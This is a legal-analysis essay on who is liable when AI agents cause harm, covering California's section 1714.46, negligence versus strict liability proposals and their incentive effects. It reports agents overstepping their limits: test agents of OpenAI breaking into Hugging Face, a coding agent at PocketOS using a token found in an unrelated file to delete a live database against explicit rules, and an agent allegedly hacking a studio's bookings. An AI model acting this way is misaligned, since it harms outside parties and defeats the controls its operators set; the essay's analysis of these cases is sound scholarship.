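California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble and found out about the attack only when Hugging Face told it. (OpenAI's technical report attributes the discovery to an internal alert on 19 July.) If California proves that OpenAI was not paying attention, it will be harder for LASST to prove in the other lawsuit that OpenAI knew.

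### What section 1714.46 rules out

LASST cites section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code to counter an argument OpenAI might raise, that its agents, not the company, broke into Hugging Face. The section, in force since 1 January 2026, bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously.

The law responds to an argument that Air Canada had tried. In 2022 the airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including fees. The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its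 chatbot was accurate. Moffatt's loss was purely financial, but a business can owe customers a duty to protect them from such losses when they rely on what it tells them.

The legislature's staff knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). The law therefore does more to block a future defence than to change who wins today. The law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted".

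The technology industry had worried that it would be broader. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which both opposed the bill, feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to make clear what a defendant can still argue:

- **Causation.** A company whose agent had access to a database can show that the data was already corrupt, or that a human employee deleted it.
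- **Foreseeability.** A developer can argue that nobody could reasonably have anticipated this kind of harm.
- **Comparative fault.** A defendant can argue that another person or company was also careless and should bear part of the loss.

The defense that the harm was unforeseeable could undo much of the law's effect. "The agent did this by itself" and "we could not have foreseen that the agent would do this" are different arguments, but the same evidence supports both. A competent lawyer will argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and the argument's success will depend largely on how specifically the court describes the harm.

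The law may matter more when a jury divides the loss. It still allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", and an AI agent is presumably neither. If so, a jury could not assign, say, 30% of the blame to the agent and leave the victim to bear that share, which would fall instead on the people and companies behind the agent.

Section 1714.46 would stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted alone, but it does not reduce what the plaintiff has to prove. It would not help LASST prove that OpenAI knew, or stop OpenAI from arguing that it did not know.

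### The database at PocketOS

OpenAI trained and ran its agents itself, so it could not blame another company for either. More often, several companies are involved. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one such incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses.

In late April 2026 PocketOS was using a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent was working in a staging environment, where programmers test changes away from the live system, when it ran into a problem with a login credential and decided to fix it. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion took about nine seconds and erased the company's live database and its backups. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent afterwards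 wrote a list of the ones it had broken.

Brinsa divides responsibility for such incidents into three layers. Developers set a system's instructions and default behaviour, deployers decide what it can access, and users make the immediate request. Anthropic and Cursor belong in the first layer, and PocketOS belongs in the other two. The cloud provider does not fit neatly into any of them, although it could have prevented the loss. Asking what each company could have done, and at what cost, is more useful than sorting them into layers.

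The cloud provider could have asked for confirmation before it deleted a volume, or kept deleted volumes for a few days. Either precaution would have been a small burden compared with the loss of a customer's entire database, so the provider looks careless under Judge Hand's formula. It could reply that its customers want to automate such operations and that the token was valid.

PocketOS could have kept a backup elsewhere and a powerful token out of the agent's reach. Both are old precautions that also protect against human mistakes. The agent found the token in an unrelated file. Leaving it there was careless, but that did not give the agent permission to use it, so Brinsa is too generous to the agent in writing that it "never exceeded the access it had been handed".

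Cursor could have made its tool require approval before running any command that destroys data. Whether Cursor was careless depends on what controls it offered and whether PocketOS had turned them off.

The case against Anthropic is the hardest to make. Its model broke explicit rules, and Anthropic is the only one of the four that could make the model less likely to do so for every customer. But no developer has trained a model that never breaks a rule, so one failure does not prove carelessness. PocketOS would have to identify a precaution that Anthropic unreasonably failed to take, such as testing for destructive actions or warning that the model might not follow written rules.

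Suppose PocketOS lost $500,000 and a jury put 40% of the fault on PocketOS, 35% on the cloud provider, 15% on Cursor and 10% on Anthropic (all invented numbers). Under California's rules, PocketOS could recover 60% of its loss, or $300,000. For financial losses, it could collect the full $300,000 from any one of the three defendants, which would then have to seek the others' shares from them. A wealthy developer with a small share of the fault could therefore bear the whole $300,000 if the other defendants cannot pay.

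Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is sceptical that agents act on their own. According to Brinsa, Ferguson said in September that when AI companies claimed a system had escaped human control, records later showed that it had done what it was told. PocketOS is a counterexample, since its agent did what its rules forbade. This doesn't much help any of the companies involved, because their people had still made the deletion possible.

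### Customers and strangers

In practice, PocketOS might recover very little because of its contracts. In their standard terms, software companies commonly promise nothing about how well the product works, exclude lost profits, and limit their total liability to roughly what the customer has paid over the past year. If PocketOS had paid Cursor $5,000 under such terms, Cursor's $75,000 share in the example would fall to $5,000.

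Courts usually enforce these terms between businesses. But in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), California's supreme court held that an agreement releasing a party from liability for its future gross negligence is generally unenforceable. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), it held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. A customer can still waive claims for ordinary negligence, which is probably all that PocketOS could prove.

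A contract cannot take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. PocketOS's customers, the car rental businesses, had presumably agreed to PocketOS's terms but not to Anthropic's terms for Cursor. If one of them lost $20,000 in bookings and sued Anthropic, Anthropic could not rely on a liability limit in its contract with Cursor. But the rental business's loss would be purely financial, so Anthropic probably owed it no duty of care. PocketOS has a better argument that it suffered property damage, since the agent destroyed its data, but its contracts limit what it can recover.

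Contracts can still affect who finally pays. A developer's terms may require its business customers to reimburse it for claims brought by third parties. A third party can sue the developer, but the developer can then pass the cost to a customer, which may be too small to pay it.

The Australian case, in which an agent allegedly hacked a fitness studio's bookings for its user, is a simpler example of harm to a stranger. Neither the studio nor the person who lost the place had agreed to the developer's terms, so no disclaimer would bind them. The user may also have been careless if he kept asking for a place in a class he knew was full, though few people would expect that request to lead to hacking. The person who was bumped lost only a class, probably too little to justify a lawsuit, but the studio might have a claim if it had to repair its booking system. An agent that hacked a hospital's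 appointments in the same way could injure someone, and then neither the developer's contracts nor the rule against recovering purely financial losses would bar the victim's claim.

### Negligence claims over chatbot deaths

The nearest rulings on physical harm concern chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had grown attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims, including negligence. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

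Conway also let Garcia's case against Google continue. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed a component of the app, its language model. The same reasoning could apply to Anthropic, whose model was a component of Cursor's agent.

*Garcia* is a limited guide because Conway decided only whether the allegations, if true, could make the companies liable. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they had been careless.

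Families have brought similar claims against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI responded that November that he had misused ChatGPT, citing its terms of use. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) brings its main accusations, defective design and failure to warn, under both strict product liability and negligence. If a court decides that a chatbot is not a product, the negligence claims can survive.

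California's courts have grouped many of these cases. One of them, over the death of a user named Amaurie, joined a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco in February 2026, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group. A trial there could decide whether a chatbot's maker took reasonable care, which *Garcia* did not decide.

A Florida case over a mass shooting concerns what a developer owes to strangers. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Courts often accept that a deliberate crime by someone else breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. OpenAI could not easily make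 that argument about Hugging Face, because no human criminal came between its test and the intrusion. The death cases involve obvious damage and a disputed cause. When an agent causes a loss, the logs often show how it happened, but the damage is easier to dispute because it is mostly money.

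## Negligence or strict liability: the legal scholars' proposals

Under current law, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and PocketOS would have to prove the same of each company it sued. Legal scholars disagree about whether the victims of AI agents should have to prove carelessness. Some would keep negligence but make it easier to prove, while others want developers to pay for at least some harms even if they were careful.

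Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but that experts think US law may not cover rogue agents.

### Judging the people who build AI

Bryan Choi, a law professor, favours negligence because it makes courts examine what people did. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) complains that most approaches to AI safety concentrate on the technology. The EU's AI Act, for example, bases some duties on how much computing power went into a model, and product liability depends on whether the product was defective. Choi thinks this focus lets engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. In a negligence case against OpenAI, a court would examine its staff's decision to restart the tests in July.

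Choi also doubts that strict liability would do much to improve safety. The usual argument for it is that developers know best how to reduce harm, and making them pay for every accident gives them a reason to do so. But if developers don't know how to prevent some kind of harm at a reasonable cost, they will pay for that harm without getting better at preventing it. Choi concedes that people who think AI is not ready for release may want strict liability anyway, because the cost would discourage release.

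Courts have already retreated from strict liability for ordinary products. Most product liability now depends on whether the manufacturer acted reasonably, partly because people see that standard as fairer.

### What is reasonable in a young industry?

Negligence requires a standard of care, and AI developers have had little time to settle on one. Choi suggests that everyone who builds AI models, even an unpaid hobbyist, should know the techniques in common use, but that nobody should have to adopt research that is not yet well established. Most disputes would probably fall between these two limits, where published standards are little help. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework lists principles such as safety and fairness but leaves it to "human judgment" how much of each is enough.

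Choi therefore considers holding AI developers to the standard that courts apply to doctors. A doctor is usually liable only for departing from the profession's accepted practice, and following a recognised minority school of medicine counts as accepted practice. The same standard would let developers try different methods while the field is changing. Experts would have to explain the custom in court, and courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices.

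The whole industry may be careless, a danger Judge Hand recognised in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radios had each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Both captains said they would have taken shelter if they had heard the forecasts, and a suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable.

Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He said courts must in the end decide what care requires. He added that there was no real custom here anyway, since only some tugs had radios. Under the doctors' standard, the owner might have escaped liability by finding enough respectable tug owners who also did without radios.

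Hand's approach suits AI better, at least for precautions that already exist. Like the radios, the monitors that OpenAI left off during its tests already existed, and a court could find that leaving them off was careless without waiting for the industry to agree on a standard. The approach is less useful where nobody has yet found a precaution that works, just as Hand could not have blamed the tug owner for lacking a radio in 1900.

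### Harm without a sale

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, defends negligence mainly because it covers more of what a developer does. He gives several cases in which a developer could do great harm without the sale or commercial distribution that product liability requires:

- It stores a model badly, and an employee steals it and uses it to kill people.
- It sends a model to the government for testing without proper security, and a foreign state intercepts it.
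- It lends a model to an outside testing company without checking whether the company is trustworthy.
- It publishes a model for anyone to download, with no commercial motive and too little testing.
- It runs an agent only for its own purposes, and the agent injures an outsider.

The general duty of care covers all of these, although courts sometimes make exceptions when the immediate cause is someone else's crime. For theft, Ramakrishnan relies on *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's supreme court recognised that anyone who holds anthrax has a duty to guard against a criminal stealing it and using it to kill someone. The OpenAI break-in is an example of the last case on the list, so a reform that only extended product liability to AI would not have helped Hugging Face.

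Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes a developer pay for all the harm a model does when the developer receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. A few people might use the answers to hurt themselves, but many more would avoid an accidental overdose, and the developer earns almost nothing from each person helped. If the developer had to pay for every injury, its cheapest option would be to make the model refuse such questions. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the information was unreasonable, so it has less reason to make the model refuse.

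Defenders of strict liability, including the economist Steven Shavell and the law professor Gabriel Weil, reply that governments should pay for those wider benefits through subsidies. Ramakrishnan counters that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about whether to let its model answer a particular question, because the developer would receive the same grant either way and could still avoid a lawsuit by having the model refuse. A subsidy for each useful answer might work, but no government could realistically run one.

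This is a strong argument about models that the public uses. It is much weaker against strict liability for an unreleased agent in a developer's own hacking test, because the public isn't using that agent to answer medical questions. A separate objection is that liability might discourage such tests, and the public benefits from what they reveal.

### Inferring carelessness from what an agent did

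OpenAI published a great deal about the July incident, but most victims will know far less about what happened inside the developer. They may also struggle to find an expert who can explain it. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them or depend on them for access to their models.

He therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine. A victim who proves that a model clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without other evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could infer carelessness, but would not have to. In a stronger version, the jury would have to find for the victim unless the developer proved that it took reasonable care.

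Negligence law already allows this kind of inference, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), the English case that made the phrase famous, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He did not have to explain how the warehouse's staff had dropped it, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows if people are careful.

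Ramakrishnan suggests recognising a malfunction when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or when it defies a clear expectation of safety. The break-in at Hugging Face meets the first criterion, and the deletion of PocketOS's database against explicit rules probably meets the second. He reasons that a developer whose model behaves this badly must either have failed to test for the behaviour or have known about it and released the model anyway.

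The PocketOS case shows a weakness in that reasoning. Every developer's models sometimes break rules, even after careful testing. A developer might reasonably release an agent that deletes something important once in ten million tasks, but a jury could not tell from one deletion whether the agent fails that rarely or once in a thousand tasks. Inferring carelessness is much safer when an agent spends days attacking another company, because somebody should have noticed. If juries always inferred carelessness from rarer and quicker failures, they would in effect be imposing strict liability.

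The malfunction doctrine would not help a victim to whom the developer owed no duty, as is often the case when the victim has lost only money. Ramakrishnan would therefore also extend the duty, so that developers must take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. One of his examples closely resembles the Hugging Face intrusion: a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, and the company spends heavily to understand the threat. He thinks a court could borrow from the federal hacking statute to define a new duty covering that expense.

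His best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court let the victims of a fraud sue the investment bank that employed the fraudster, because they alleged that the bank knew or should have known he was likely to commit it. The court allowed the suit even though their loss was purely financial. OpenAI likewise had warnings about its agents. A developer is arguably more responsible than the bank was, since it made the agent, while the bank only hired the fraudster. But the decision concerned a human employee, and a court might well leave such a large extension to the legislature.

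### Which harms should a developer foresee?

A developer may also argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. To make this argument harder to win, Cecil Abungu, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026) that a court should ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted the exact path to it.

Abungu argues that AI is unpredictable because of choices developers made, though scholars often treat the unpredictability as a fact of nature that makes blame difficult. Developers chose large neural networks because these perform better than simpler systems whose workings people can follow, and they chose to let agents learn their own strategies. Since developers made these choices and profit from them, Abungu argues, it would be unfair to let them use the unpredictability as an excuse.

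Abungu's main reform concerns the duty of care, which a judge decides before a jury hears the case. At this stage, some American courts, such as Oregon's, practically assume that the harm was foreseeable, while others, such as New York's, examine the facts of each case and may dismiss a claim because the particular accident seems too strange. Abungu wants judges in every state to accept that an autonomous agent might injure someone through misuse, malfunction or pursuing the wrong goal. The developer could still argue to the jury that it took reasonable care, or that the particular injury was too remote.

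Abungu gives the example of a hospital agent that schedules operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, who dies as a result. The developer says the mistake came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. A judge who focuses on that interaction might find that the developer owed the patient no duty. Under Abungu's rule, the developer owed a duty because a malfunctioning hospital agent could foreseeably injure a patient, and the jury would then consider how well the developer had tested the agent.

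The conclusion is sensible and close to how courts already treat human carelessness. Two people who drive home equally drunk are equally negligent, even if one hits a mailbox and the other kills somebody. The argument about choice is less convincing. Abungu mentions decision trees and rule-based systems as more transparent alternatives, but nobody knows how to build a capable general-purpose agent from them. The developers' real choice was whether to build the agent at all, and they could defend building it by pointing to the agent's benefits.

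Abungu also limits the proposal to personal injury, because the law protects people's bodies more strongly than their money. It would therefore not help Hugging Face or PocketOS. It would be most useful in a case like the hospital's, where the damage is obvious and the developer disputes almost everything else.

### The gaps that Weil sees in negligence

Weil (2026) thinks reforms of this kind do not go far enough, and in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

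Weil's basic objection to negligence is that the plaintiff must name a precaution the defendant should have taken. Some dangerous behaviour emerges in ways that current science cannot predict or prevent, so there may be no such precaution to name. The developer could have avoided the harm by not deploying the model, but in Weil's view courts deciding negligence consider only how carefully the developer carried out an activity, not whether it should have carried it out at all.

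The usual illustration is a truck driver who takes a long route to the shops because it is prettier, which exposes more pedestrians to danger. No court would call the detour negligent if he drove well. Under strict liability, he would pay for any accident on the way, so he would have to consider whether the view was worth the extra risk.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts sometimes do find an activity itself negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He adds that a developer would risk punitive damages if it told a jury that it had released a dangerous model because it could not make the model safer.

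He is right that negligence can cover the decision to deploy, but *Lance* concerned a drug with no acceptable use. Most agents will be useful to millions of people and occasionally do someone ruinous harm. If the benefits outweigh the harm, deploying the agent is reasonable and the victim recovers nothing. Weil's objection still applies in those cases, because the company profits from the agent while a stranger bears some of the losses it causes.

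Weil also argues that causation is too hard to prove. Suppose a developer skipped a safety test and its model later injured someone. The victim would have to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or withheld the model. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. California's supreme court made the motel prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A court could similarly shift the burden of proof to a developer that kept no logs of its agents' actions.

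Even strict liability would require the victim to show whose agent did the damage. This may be impossible if the attacker used a model that anyone can download and run without leaving records. A hospital that cannot tell which of five models was used to attack it gains little from a rule that would make the model's developer pay without proof of fault.

Another gap appears when an agent does something that would be a tort if a human did it, but nobody was careless in building or using the agent. For example, an agent shopping for party supplies might defraud a stranger even though its developer and user both behaved reasonably. Ramakrishnan's new duty would not close this gap, because liability would still depend on carelessness. Closing it means making some company liable for the agent's conduct, as an employer is liable for an employee's.

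### When the loss exceeds what the developer owns

Both rules work badly when a developer is judgment-proof, but Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three sets of safety measures. The table adds the average cost of each choice, counting both the measures and the expected losses.

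| Safety measures | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Average cost to the developer under strict liability | Average cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive measures. But the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so under strict liability it does best with the basic ones. The advanced measures would cost it another $40 million and reduce its expected losses by only $25 million, because most of the benefit goes to people it could not have compensated.

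Under negligence, a developer that takes the required care owes nothing. If the court requires the advanced measures, the developer can avoid liability by spending $50 million on them, which is less than the $60 million that the basic measures would cost it on average. It therefore takes more care than it would under strict liability.

However, negligence does not solve the problem in the same example. If the court requires the comprehensive measures, the developer must spend $200 million to avoid liability. Doing nothing and risking bankruptcy costs only $100 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would ignore the court's standard. Ramakrishnan accepts that no form of liability can deal adequately with losses this large. He also warns that a developer already facing ruin might take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

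### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposed a different solution in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Because a developer cannot pay after a catastrophe, Weil would have courts add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation after a smaller accident that shows how close a catastrophe was. These damages would reflect the larger risk that the developer took.

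Suppose an agent breaks into an electricity company's computers and causes $1 million of damage before engineers stop it. The evidence shows that releasing the agent carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collapse of the whole grid, with losses of $1 trillion. No developer could pay that and no insurer would cover it. The expected loss is

$1 trillion × 1/1,000 = $1 billion.

The developer would therefore pay $1 million in compensation and about $1 billion in punitive damages. Expecting to pay that much would give it reason to spend far more on safety than the $1 million accident alone would justify.

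The calculation assumes a developer taking this risk would face about one such lawsuit. If the developer would typically cause ten smaller accidents, the award for each should be about $100 million, or the developer would pay for the same risk ten times. If the chance of any smaller accident before the catastrophe were only 1 in 10, the award would have to be $10 billion to have the same effect.

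The proposal addresses the judgment-proof problem more directly than any version of negligence, but courts would find it very hard to apply. Nobody can measure a 1-in-1,000 chance of something that has never happened. One expert might estimate the chance at 1 in 100, which would make the award $10 billion, and another at 1 in 100,000, which would make it $10 million.

American law is also a serious obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similarly bad conduct, whereas Weil would allow them without it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and Weil's award would be a thousand times the compensation. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because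 the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all of Weil's $1 billion would be for risk to such people. A legislature might avoid the problem by making the developer pay the money to the state as a charge for risk, which would be closer to regulation than to tort.

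Also, if staff catch an escaped agent before it hurts anyone outside the company, nobody can sue over the near miss, however dangerous it was.

### Is advanced AI abnormally dangerous?

Keith Porcaro wants the law to apply strict liability to advanced AI, as it does to blasting. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), a summary of American law that many courts follow, lists six factors for courts to weigh when deciding whether an activity is dangerous enough for strict liability: how likely harm is, how serious it could be, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, whether the activity is common, whether it suits its location, and whether its value outweighs the danger.

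Porcaro does well on the first two. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported in 2026 that their models had broken into real systems, and an agent that can break into an AI company's systems might also break into a hospital's.

The factor about care is harder for him. By OpenAI's own account, better monitoring would have caught the July activity before the break-in. If ordinary precautions would have worked, the activity was run carelessly but was not necessarily abnormally dangerous. Judge Richard Posner reasoned this way in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. He refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because carelessness had probably caused the leak and negligence law could deal with that. Stronger evidence of negligence would therefore weaken Hugging Face's argument for strict liability.

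Whether AI is common depends on how a court describes the activity. More than a billion people use AI, but only a few companies test powerful hacking agents with their safeguards off. Blasting likewise counts as uncommon because few people do it, even though many benefit. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) makes this factor decisive by excluding any activity in common usage from strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. It treats electricity lines as common, although a single company may run them, because they connect to almost everyone's home. A developer could make the same argument about a popular chatbot. Ramakrishnan expects the argument for strict liability to weaken further as more companies build models with dangerous abilities.

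The factor about place made sense for explosives, which are safer in a quarry than in a city. For an agent, the nearest equivalent of a quarry is a computer with no internet connection. A hacking test on a connected network is closer to blasting in a city, even if the developer has tried to isolate it.

Porcaro's claim about social value is too broad. Advanced AI has medical and scientific uses, and few courts would find those uses less valuable than their dangers. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous abilities are hard to separate from useful ones, because a model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and the people who repair it. Courts have also generally refused to treat selling a dangerous product, such as a gun, as abnormally dangerous when the harm comes from a buyer's misuse.

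Porcaro's argument is much stronger for a developer's own tests of hacking agents than for advanced AI in general, because few companies run such tests, the possible harm is great, and no customer shares the blame. Even so, a court might follow Posner and ask why negligence is not enough. Ryan Calo predicts that courts will not adopt strict liability for AI on their own, which seems right for ordinary products and probably right for these tests too. Legislatures do not have to follow the Restatement and could impose strict liability by statute.

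### The position in English law

English courts are even less likely to take that step. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts under the senior judge Geoffrey Vos, considers existing English law largely able to deal with harm from AI, according to its 2026 statement on the subject. Its statements do not bind courts but are meant to reduce uncertainty about new technology. An AI system is not a legal person, so a victim cannot sue it, and nobody is vicariously liable for what it does. A victim who has no contract with the developer or deployer will usually have to prove negligence.

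English law has no general equivalent of the American rule on abnormally dangerous activities. In *Read v J Lyons* (1947), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim of a government inspector who was injured by an explosion in a munitions factory but did not allege negligence. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), Lord Goff said that Parliament should generally decide which high-risk operations carry strict liability, rather than the courts, because legislation can define exactly which operations are covered and who must pay. Parliament has done this for nuclear sites and, since 2018, for self-driving cars, whose insurers must compensate crash victims without proof of negligence.

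## Could liability make AI less safe?

The arguments for making AI developers pay for harm, with or without proof of carelessness, assume that liability will lead developers to do more to prevent it. Critics reply that developers might instead stop looking for dangers, keep quiet about accidents or withdraw useful products. Researchers have found some of these effects in other industries, but most are still predictions for AI companies.

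### Is it safer not to know?

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong after the Hugging Face break-in, proposed that whoever runs an AI model should be liable for its actions as if they had taken them themselves. A commenter pointed out that the main alternative, making developers pay only when they are negligent, gives them a reason "to not produce evidence of risks". A record that a developer knew of a danger and released the model anyway would help to prove negligence.

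People made this argument long before AI agents existed. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, argues that product liability leads firms to avoid research if the results would put them at a disadvantage in court.

Some invented numbers show when the argument works. Suppose a test costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw. The flaw costs 5 to fix and would otherwise cause 100 of harm. Running the test and fixing whatever it finds costs, on average,

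1 + 10% × 5 = 1.5.

Skipping the test leads to harm of 10 on average, so the public would want the developer to run it. The liability rule determines whether the developer gains by running it.

| Rule | Average cost to the developer of not testing | Average cost of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10 | 1.5 |
| Negligence, if courts punish only flaws the developer knew about | 0 | 1.5 |
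| Negligence, if courts treat failing to test as a breach | 10 | 1.5 |

Liability could discourage testing if courts punish developers only for flaws they knew about, because a developer could then avoid paying by not looking for flaws. Strict liability removes this incentive, since the developer pays whether or not it knew. Whether negligence liability discourages testing therefore depends on whether courts count a failure to test as a breach.

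Ordinary negligence law is closer to the last row of the table, because liability depends on what the developer should have known as well as what it knew. Judge Hand's formula applies to a test just as it does to an attendant on a barge. The test and the likely repair cost 1.5 and avert 10 of harm, so skipping the test is careless. American courts have taken a similar view of manufacturers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a product liability case about a worker made ill by asbestos insulation, a federal appeals court said that a manufacturer must test its products and keep up with scientific research. The manufacturers had never tested how their insulation affected the people who installed it, and the court did not accept their ignorance as a defense.

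But a victim has to discover and prove that the developer skipped the test. Skipping it therefore costs the developer, on average, 10 multiplied by the probability that the victim can do this. Testing is still cheaper as long as that probability is above 15%, which is a fairly low threshold.

The records that testing creates make the problem worse. Engineers write down many worries that come to nothing, and after an accident a jury may treat one of them as proof that the company knew of the danger. Suppose such records add 3 to the developer's expected legal costs, bringing the total cost of testing to 4.5. If victims could prove only 40% of the time that a test was missing, not testing would cost 4, so the developer would save money by not testing.

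Negligence liability most discourages research into dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A court would hardly have blamed a developer in 2024 for not studying whether hundreds of agents might organise an attack through a hidden message board, but a developer that studied this and found that they might would have created evidence against itself. Strict liability removes most of the problem, because the developer would have to pay for the damage whether or not it knew of the danger, and so gains by learning how to prevent the attack. Some of the problem remains because punitive damages and criminal charges often depend on what a company knew.

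There is no public evidence that an AI developer has skipped a safety test for fear of liability. OpenAI ran its July tests to find out how dangerous its models were. But liability could encourage a cynical company to delete evidence. Some of the most damaging evidence against OpenAI in this incident is the agents' written reasoning, and a developer that deleted such records every night would be harder to sue. Courts can discourage this by shifting the burden of proof to the developer, as in the case of the motel pool without a lifeguard.

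### Insurance and compulsory disclosure

Economists have studied the same incentive more formally. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) builds on a 1992 paper by Steven Shavell that distinguished several versions of negligence. Under "complete" negligence, a firm that fails to inform itself about a risk is negligent, however careful it is otherwise. Under "actual information" negligence, courts ask only whether the firm took the care that suited what it knew. Under this second rule, an ignorant firm must still guard against the average risk, a duty the example above leaves out. But learning more makes the firm worse off if informed firms have to spend more on care on average.

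Bajtelsmit and Thistle also find that, under strict liability, insurance can discourage firms from investigating their risks. Before a firm investigates, it can buy insurance at a price that reflects the average risk. Afterwards, the price depends on what it found, so a risk-averse firm may prefer not to know. This matters only if the information would save little money. In the example, testing saves 8.5 on average, and few firms would forgo that to avoid an uncertain premium. The effect is more plausible for a danger that a test can reveal but nobody knows how to fix cheaply. An insurer can also prevent it by charging every firm the same premium and refunding the cost of extra precautions to firms that discover they need them.

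A developer might test its agent but hide the result. A law could force it to publish, but Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, explain how such a law can backfire. In their model, a firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is, and customers buy less of a product they believe to be dangerous. When disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good news and conceals bad news. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of a silent firm, because they cannot tell whether it is hiding bad news or never investigated. Mandatory disclosure prevents the firm from concealing bad news, which makes investigating less valuable to it, so fewer firms investigate.

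In the model, negligence liability does not change this problem, because every firm takes the care the law requires, so none is liable and customers still bear the losses from accidents. Under strict liability, customers know they will be compensated and ignore the risk, so a disclosure rule does not affect what firms learn.

Two assumptions in Polinsky and Shavell's model weaken it as an argument against compulsory disclosure by AI developers. The first is that a firm chooses its precautions before it learns about the danger. Information therefore changes prices and sales but never leads anyone to fix a flaw, even though fixing flaws is the main reason for testing an agent. The second is that the people at risk are customers. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests and could not have protected itself by declining to buy something.

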